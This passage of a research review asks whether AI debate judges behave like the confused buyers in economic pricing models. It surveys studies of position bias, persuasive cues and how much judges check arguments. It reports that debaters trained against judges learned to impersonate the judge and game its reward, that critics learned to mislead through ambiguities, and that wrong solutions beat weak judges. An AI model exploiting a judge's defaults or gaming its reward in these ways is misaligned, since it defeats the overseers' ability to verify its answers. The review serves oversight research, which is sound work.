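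A more careful judge should be right more often, but the false side's arguments should stay just as complex. If a₁ falls from 0.4 to 0.2, accuracy rises from 80% to 90%, but complexity is still the false side's best choice. Chioveanu found the same pattern among better-informed buyers. This prediction assumes that care reduces the judge's confusion but does not change what he does when confused.

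If the judge also tends to favour the simpler side, greater care on his part can lead the false side to return to complex arguments. Suppose he favours the simpler side in 80% of the cases that confuse him. At a₀ = 0.1, the false side argues simply and wins 5% of debates. If he gets better at comparing simple arguments and a₀ falls to 0.04, arguing simply would win the false side only 2%, so it returns to complex arguments and wins 4%. His accuracy still rises from 95% to 96%, whereas better-informed buyers in Edwards's market could end up paying more.

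Finally, telling the judge that complexity is a warning sign should make the false side's arguments simpler, but only after that side has had time to adapt. Accuracy should rise on questions whose true answers have simple defences and fall on the others. To detect this, an experimenter would have to sort the questions before the debates begin, for example by asking experts to defend each true answer within a short word limit. The prediction assumes that the judge uses the warning only when he is confused. If he used it instead of reading the arguments, he would pick the false answer whenever its defence was simple and the true answer's was complicated.

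## Do human and AI judges behave like the modelled buyers?

The predictions about debate depend on what a judge does when he can't tell which side is right. In the currency model he falls back on a default, and in the sampling model he assumes that the part he has seen is typical of the whole. Researchers have tested similar habits in AI shopping agents, AI judges and people, mostly in 2025 and 2026. Almost none of these studies set out to test the seller models, so the behaviour they tested sometimes only roughly matches what the models assume.

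### The same offer in different formats

AI shopping agents provide the most direct test, because the experimenter knows what each offer is worth. Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, gave language models pairs of headphones or coffee machines with the same price, rating and specifications, and asked which they would recommend. They then changed one product's description and raised that product's price until the model chose it only half the time. The price increase at that point measures how much the new description was worth. The main dataset covers seven models and 113,472 trials.

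GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, responded the same way to a rating on one scale and the same rating converted to another, and to a percentage and the equivalent fraction. But it accepted a price about 22% higher for headphones described as kept by 9 out of 10 buyers than for headphones described as returned by 1 out of 10, although the two descriptions are equivalent. Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, showed no such preference.

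The experiment tests the currency model's assumption that a buyer can always compare two prices in the same format. It doesn't reproduce the model itself, where the price formats block comparison, because all the prices were in dollars. When two products were identical except that one cost 10% more, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Llama-3.3-70B chose the more expensive one at most 1% of the time. Claude Haiku chose it 18% of the time, GPT-4o mini 35% and Amazon's Nova Micro 44%. If a model chooses at random whenever it fails to compare the prices, Haiku compared them 64% of the time, GPT-4o mini 30% and Nova Micro 12%. Some models may also have treated a higher price as a sign of quality. The assumption therefore holds only for the stronger models in the set.

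*CAVEAT* (Li, Epperson and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents in nine simulated online shops, each built in two versions with the same products, prices and best purchase. One version was neutral, and the other used eight common sales techniques, including sponsored listings, rankings that favour certain products, and costs that appear late. Agents from five model families bought the best product in 78.6% of attempts in the neutral shops and 17.3% in the shops that used the sales techniques.

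Drip pricing, in which part of the cost appears only later, is the technique closest to a confusing price format. Here the search results showed the price of a basic version, and only the product's own page showed the price of the version the user had asked for. Drip pricing alone cut GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate from 100% to 83% at a low reasoning setting. GPT-5.6 Terra, a weaker model, made 35 bad purchases in 60 attempts, and all 35 were of the drip-priced product.

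A buyer in the currency model would have known he couldn't compare these prices. Terra instead treated an incomplete price as the full one, which makes it more like the hotel guest who overlooks the cost of parking. With all eight techniques in use, Sol bought the best product in 52% of attempts at the low reasoning setting and 90% at the high one. Piccione and Spiegler take a buyer's ability to compare as given, but an AI judge's ability depends partly on how much computation the organiser pays for.

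People may also fail to use a price they can see. *Accuracy Is Not Welfare* cites experiments on index funds in which making fees easier to find did not always lead people to the cheapest fund. In a field experiment with payday loans, however, showing more clearly how fees add up changed borrowers' behavior. The paper's own experiment gives AI buyers the correct total payment for each contract but leaves out the cost of verifying it, which someone would have to bear in a debate.

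### What an undecided judge falls back on

An undecided AI judge often favours an option because of its position on the page. Buecheler and colleagues found that GPT-4o chose the first-listed product in 56% of trials, and in about 65% when the descriptions gave it little information. Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model, chose the first product about 97% of the time.

For most AI models this default was weak. With identical products, the first position was worth at most 3.2% of the price to the models that responded well to price, and 14% to GPT-4o mini. A confused buyer in the currency model, by contrast, would stay with his seller at any price up to £1. The difference is partly due to the design, because the AI models saw both prices in dollars and needed the default only to break near-ties.

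Judges of written answers have position defaults too, but the direction varies. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini preferred the first answer on 21 of 29 questions. In *BayesJudge* (2026), the same model compared pairs of summaries, and in 329 cases its verdict depended on their order. It favoured the second position in 273 of those and the first in 27. Claude Haiku 4.5 favoured the second position in 794 cases and the first in one. So an organiser who learns a judge's default on one task can't assume it will be the same on another.

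Averaging results across questions can also hide a judge's default. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, GPT-4.1-mini had no significant overall preference for either position, but presentation order significantly affected its verdict on 24 of the 29 questions.

The currency model makes confusion depend only on the two formats, so a buyer is as likely to miss a large price difference as a small one. AI judges seem to behave differently. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that the position of the answers affects a judge's choice most when they are close in quality. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) cites the same finding and adds that a difference in length does not have this effect. This pattern should help an honest debater whose opponent's case is plainly bad, but it helps less against a long argument with one hidden flaw, which may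 look almost as good as a sound one.

One result fits the currency model well. In *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026), AI judges who saw two identical plain answers always declared a tie, in either order. Order affected their verdicts when one answer displayed a feature such as citations and the other did not. Identical answers are an easy case, though, and these judges could call a tie. A debate judge usually has to name a winner, just as Buecheler and colleagues' shoppers had to choose a product. Allowing ties might help an organiser see when the judge could not compare the two sides.

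The order in which a request names qualities can also settle trade-offs. Li, Epperson and colleagues asked GPT-5.6 Sol for products that were best on two qualities, such as a laptop with low weight and long battery life, without ranking the two. Of the products it had looked at, Sol bought the one that was best on the first-named quality in 45 of 50 attempts. When they reversed the order, it bought the one that was best on the new first-named quality in 41 of 50. Bachi and Spiegler's buyers judge by a random attribute when they have no default, but Sol's choice of attribute was predictable, so whoever words the question could exploit it.

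### Features that attract the judge

No format in the currency model can draw a buyer to the worse offer, but many surface features attract AI systems. Calling a product a best-seller with over 10,000 customers was worth 13% of its price to GPT-4o, and a recommendation from audio experts was worth 20%. To check whether the extra sentence mattered more than its content, Buecheler and colleagues gave the rival product a neutral sentence of the same length, and the best-seller claim was still worth 11%.

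Some of this is reasonable, because an expert's recommendation is evidence of quality. GPT-4o also responded to the relevance of the expertise, as a recommendation for a coffee machine was worth only 2% from audio experts but 22% from suitable experts. The models differed widely. For Claude Sonnet, the audio experts' recommendation was worth 1.6%, and a warning that few items were left in stock made it less likely to choose the product.

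People appear to be less sensitive than AI agents to such features. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025) reports that people's choices shifted by 4 percentage points in response to product order, 5 to ratings, 9.4 to prices and 9.9 to persuasive nudges. The same kinds of change shifted AI agents' choices by 90 points or more in some cases. The effect of nudges on people is close to the 8.6 points by which rhetorical manipulation moved verdicts in Liu and colleagues' debate experiment, although the two tasks have little else in common.

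### How much the judge checks

The sampling buyer makes mistakes because he looks at too little of the offer. AI agents often read far more than people do and still fail to act on what they read. Huang and Xiao (2026), in *Who Keeps the Gains from Personal AI Assistants?*, simulated a car-rental market in which language models played the renters. The 20-clause contract included an extra that cost up to $12 unless the renter cancelled it by a deadline stated deep in the text. The renters opened the small print on 82.5% of days, whereas in field studies 0.1% to 1% of human shoppers opened a licence agreement. Yet the renters cancelled in time on only 36% of rentals.

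An AI assistant that gave advice raised this figure to 93%, and one that could also cancel for the renter raised it to 97%. The unassisted renters resemble Eliaz and Spiegler's naive customers more than Spiegler's sampling buyers, although missing a deadline doesn't prove that they expected to meet it.

Huang and Xiao also tested a concern that follows from Gabaix and Laibson's model. If half the renters avoid the hidden fees, sellers might raise the daily rate, leaving renters without an assistant to pay both. Based on renters' measured behaviour, the forecast was that those without an assistant would pay an extra $3.60 a day. In 30 simulated markets, sellers did raise the daily rate, by $4.40 on average, but they also cut the fees. Renters without an assistant paid $0.38 more a day, a change too small to distinguish from zero.

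Shopping agents look at much less when they have to find the information themselves. Li, Epperson and colleagues' largest shop listed 2,112 products over 88 pages of results. GPT-5.6 Sol at its high reasoning setting bought the best product 90% of the time when the presentation was neutral, but never in 50 attempts when the shop used sales techniques. In all 50, the agent stopped at the first page. This is the variant of the sampling model in which the seller chooses the sample. In a smaller shop, moving an inferior product to a sponsored position raised the number of agents that looked at it from 45 of 60 to all 60, and the number that bought it from none to 48.

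Li, Epperson and colleagues had the agent follow a fixed procedure of writing down the user's aims before browsing and verifying its decision before paying. This raised Sol's success rate in the largest shop from zero to 80%. Qwen3.5-27B, a smaller open model, reached only 4% with the same procedure in an easier shop, so a weak judge may not be able to follow good instructions.

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, a stronger model proposed a solution to a programming or logic problem, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker judge decided whether it was right. In the comparison condition, called consultancy, the judge heard only from the proposer. The researchers measured checking by reading transcripts to see how often the judge had worked through the problem itself before giving a correct verdict. Accuracy here is macro-F1, a score that gives equal weight to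 the judge's performance on right and wrong solutions.

| Debaters and judge | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate | Change in accuracy score with debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, judge Opus 4.5 | 100% | 100% | +15.7 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, judge Gemini 3 Flash | 88% | 91% | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, judge Qwen3.5-35B | 99% | 98% | +14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B, judge gpt-oss-20B | 82% | 31% | +1.4 (not significant) |
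| Qwen3.5-35B, judge Qwen3-4B | 67% | 53% | −0.2 (not significant) |

The third gain fell to 7.3 points when the judge had simpler instructions. In the last two rows, the judge checked less once a critic had spoken, and summarised the critic's view instead of testing it. In none of the seller models does a rival's criticism of an offer reduce a buyer's ability to compare. But in those two pairings the critic was also no better than the judge at spotting wrong solutions. With only five pairings, the experiment can't separate the effect of the judge's reduced checking from that of the critic's weakness. A later update by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, adds mathematics problems and concludes that debate helps only judges above a certain level of ability.

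The formula for sampling N steps describes an argument that gets longer while its flaw stays the same, and none of these experiments varies length in this way. The human debates of 2020 are still the main evidence that a long argument can hide an error from both the judge and the opponent.

### How accurate judges are in debates

Early experiments on QuALITY, the set of questions about long passages, gave mixed results on whether debate helps. Short debates in 2022 did not help. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), human debaters could continue for as long as the judge wanted. The judge could question them but saw only the excerpts they quoted. Under these conditions, debate beat consultancy, in which one adviser argues for an assigned answer.

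Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) replaced the human debaters with AI systems and again hid the passage from the judge. Debate beat consultancy, and more persuasive debaters made the judge more accurate. When Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) used problems where the judge could see all the material, debate did not consistently beat a judge who answered without one. Part of the earlier benefit therefore probably came from debaters quoting evidence that the judge lacked. The seller models have no equivalent, because a price format adds no information.

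The comparison with consultancy had another weakness. Julian Michael explained in a talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate*, that the earlier AI judge had believed the lone adviser about 90% of the time, which made consultancy look worse than it had to. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) used a judge without this fault and debaters trained to win. The judge still became more accurate as the debaters grew stronger, a pattern that was clear only for debate.

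Later work measured what the judge believed beforehand. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* tested 507 people in five conditions, on little-known scientific and technical subjects such as mirror life. About half of them began with a false belief about the subject. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for three turns each, with at most 100 words a turn. The same debates went to AI judges, who gave an answer before and after reading:

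| Judge | Right before the debate | Right after it |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

The changes for people, GPT-5.2 and Gemma are statistically significant. Consultancy did not help people, whose accuracy went from 51% to 49%. The AI judges had less room to improve because most of them could already answer the questions correctly. Gemma's accuracy fell, which is hard to reconcile with a judge that merely fails to compare. If Gemma had kept its first answer whenever the debate confused it, its accuracy could not have fallen, so the false side must have persuaded it in many cases.

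A vote among several people, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy from 46% to 65%. Discussion after the debate added nothing. Votes among copies of one AI model did not significantly raise accuracy, and making three copies reach a consensus lowered it from 49% to 44%. In mixed panels of seven judges, drawn at random from five AI models, discussion raised accuracy from 58% to 64%. This is what one would expect if an AI judge's errors come from its defaults, because copies share the same defaults and a vote can only cancel errors that differ.

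### What debaters learn when they train to win

In the Google DeepMind run, Kenton and colleagues compared debate with training in which Alice faced the judge alone. Without Bob, she learned to impersonate the judge in her solutions, writing comments as if the verdict were already in her favour. She did this in about 90% of solutions by the time training was 30% complete. The judge's responses shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. Alice's reward kept rising while her accuracy fell.

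With Bob present and limited to a short critique, these habits did not become dominant, and the judge's verdicts stayed about as reliable as before. Alice's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, against 72.6% without Bob and 77.3% when the researchers rewarded her directly for correct answers. Her peak was only slightly higher with Bob than without him, but she stayed near it, which matters more when nobody has the right answers to judge when to stop training.

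Arguments did grow longer when the rules allowed it, and Bob won almost every debate without a word limit. If the judge had tossed a coin when confused, Bob would have won only about two thirds of them. Alice was right about two thirds of the time early in training, so he would have won the third in which she was wrong and half of the rest. Either the judge sided with the critic when unsure, or it preferred longer arguments. Kenton and colleagues attribute the result to a preference for length.

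Training made the answers more truthful, but not the critiques. Bob was instructed to confirm correct solutions, and early in training he often did. By the end he rarely conceded, and instead looked for ambiguities in the wording of the problem. Wells and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment with smaller models and also found that answers improved while the critic learned to mislead the judge.

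Kenton and colleagues found that Bob, the honest critic, learned to classify solutions well when rewarded for doing so correctly, but improved only slowly when rewarded for persuading the judge of the right verdict. The hide-and-seek game assumes that an honest debater can make the truth visible by choosing the right format, but Bob had trouble finding a way to show the judge the truth he could learn to recognise.

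Arcadia Alignment, a research group, approximated training by generating 50 solutions to each problem and favouring those that the judge scored highest. On programming problems, the proposer then won a larger share of debates but became less accurate. Adding a critic reversed this drop in accuracy. Giving the proposer extra thinking text equal to the length of a full debate did not, so the added text alone does not explain the critic's benefit on these problems. Also selecting the most persuasive critiques made no measurable difference, but the main tests covered only 28 problems across three fields.

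A debater may not need rhetoric or tricks to beat a judge who checks too little. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026), models trained against AI judges on school mathematics won with ordinary wrong solutions.

### The results against the predictions

Two of the predictions for debate hold up reasonably well. The first is that debaters who can choose their answers should prefer true ones. When Kenton and colleagues instructed Alice to give wrong answers, training for reward overrode the instruction, and her accuracy recovered to about the level she reached without it, apparently because solving the problem was the easier way to win. The second is that debaters should not cycle through strategies as sellers do. The researchers matched Alice and Bob from different stages of training against each other and saw no clear cycles, though the word limit may have contributed by ruling out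 some strategies.

The value of a reply is less clear. In the currency model, a debater who can answer in its opponent's format makes comparison possible. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, removing the replies left 94% to 99% of verdicts unchanged in the pairings where debate helped. Replies gave an advantage with DeepMind's weakened judge but not with its normal one. In Arcadia Alignment's tests, replies helped with programming and visual puzzles but did harm with formal proofs. Most of these debaters weren't trained to use replies, so the results are weak evidence of what a skilled debater would do with one.

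The central prediction, that the false side will write the more complex argument, remains untested, because none of these studies compares the complexity of true and false arguments as debaters learn. Most of the designs also leave little room for a difference. Debaters with 100 words a turn can't overwhelm a judge with detail. In the experiment with 507 people, they also had to keep to one consistent line of reasoning.

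The problems were also easier for the judges than the ones debate is meant for. DeepMind's judge could solve about two thirds of the mathematics problems alone, so it could often reach the right verdict without comparing the two sides. Bob's bluffs began to work once the judge's reasoning was restricted and it had to rely more on what the debaters wrote.
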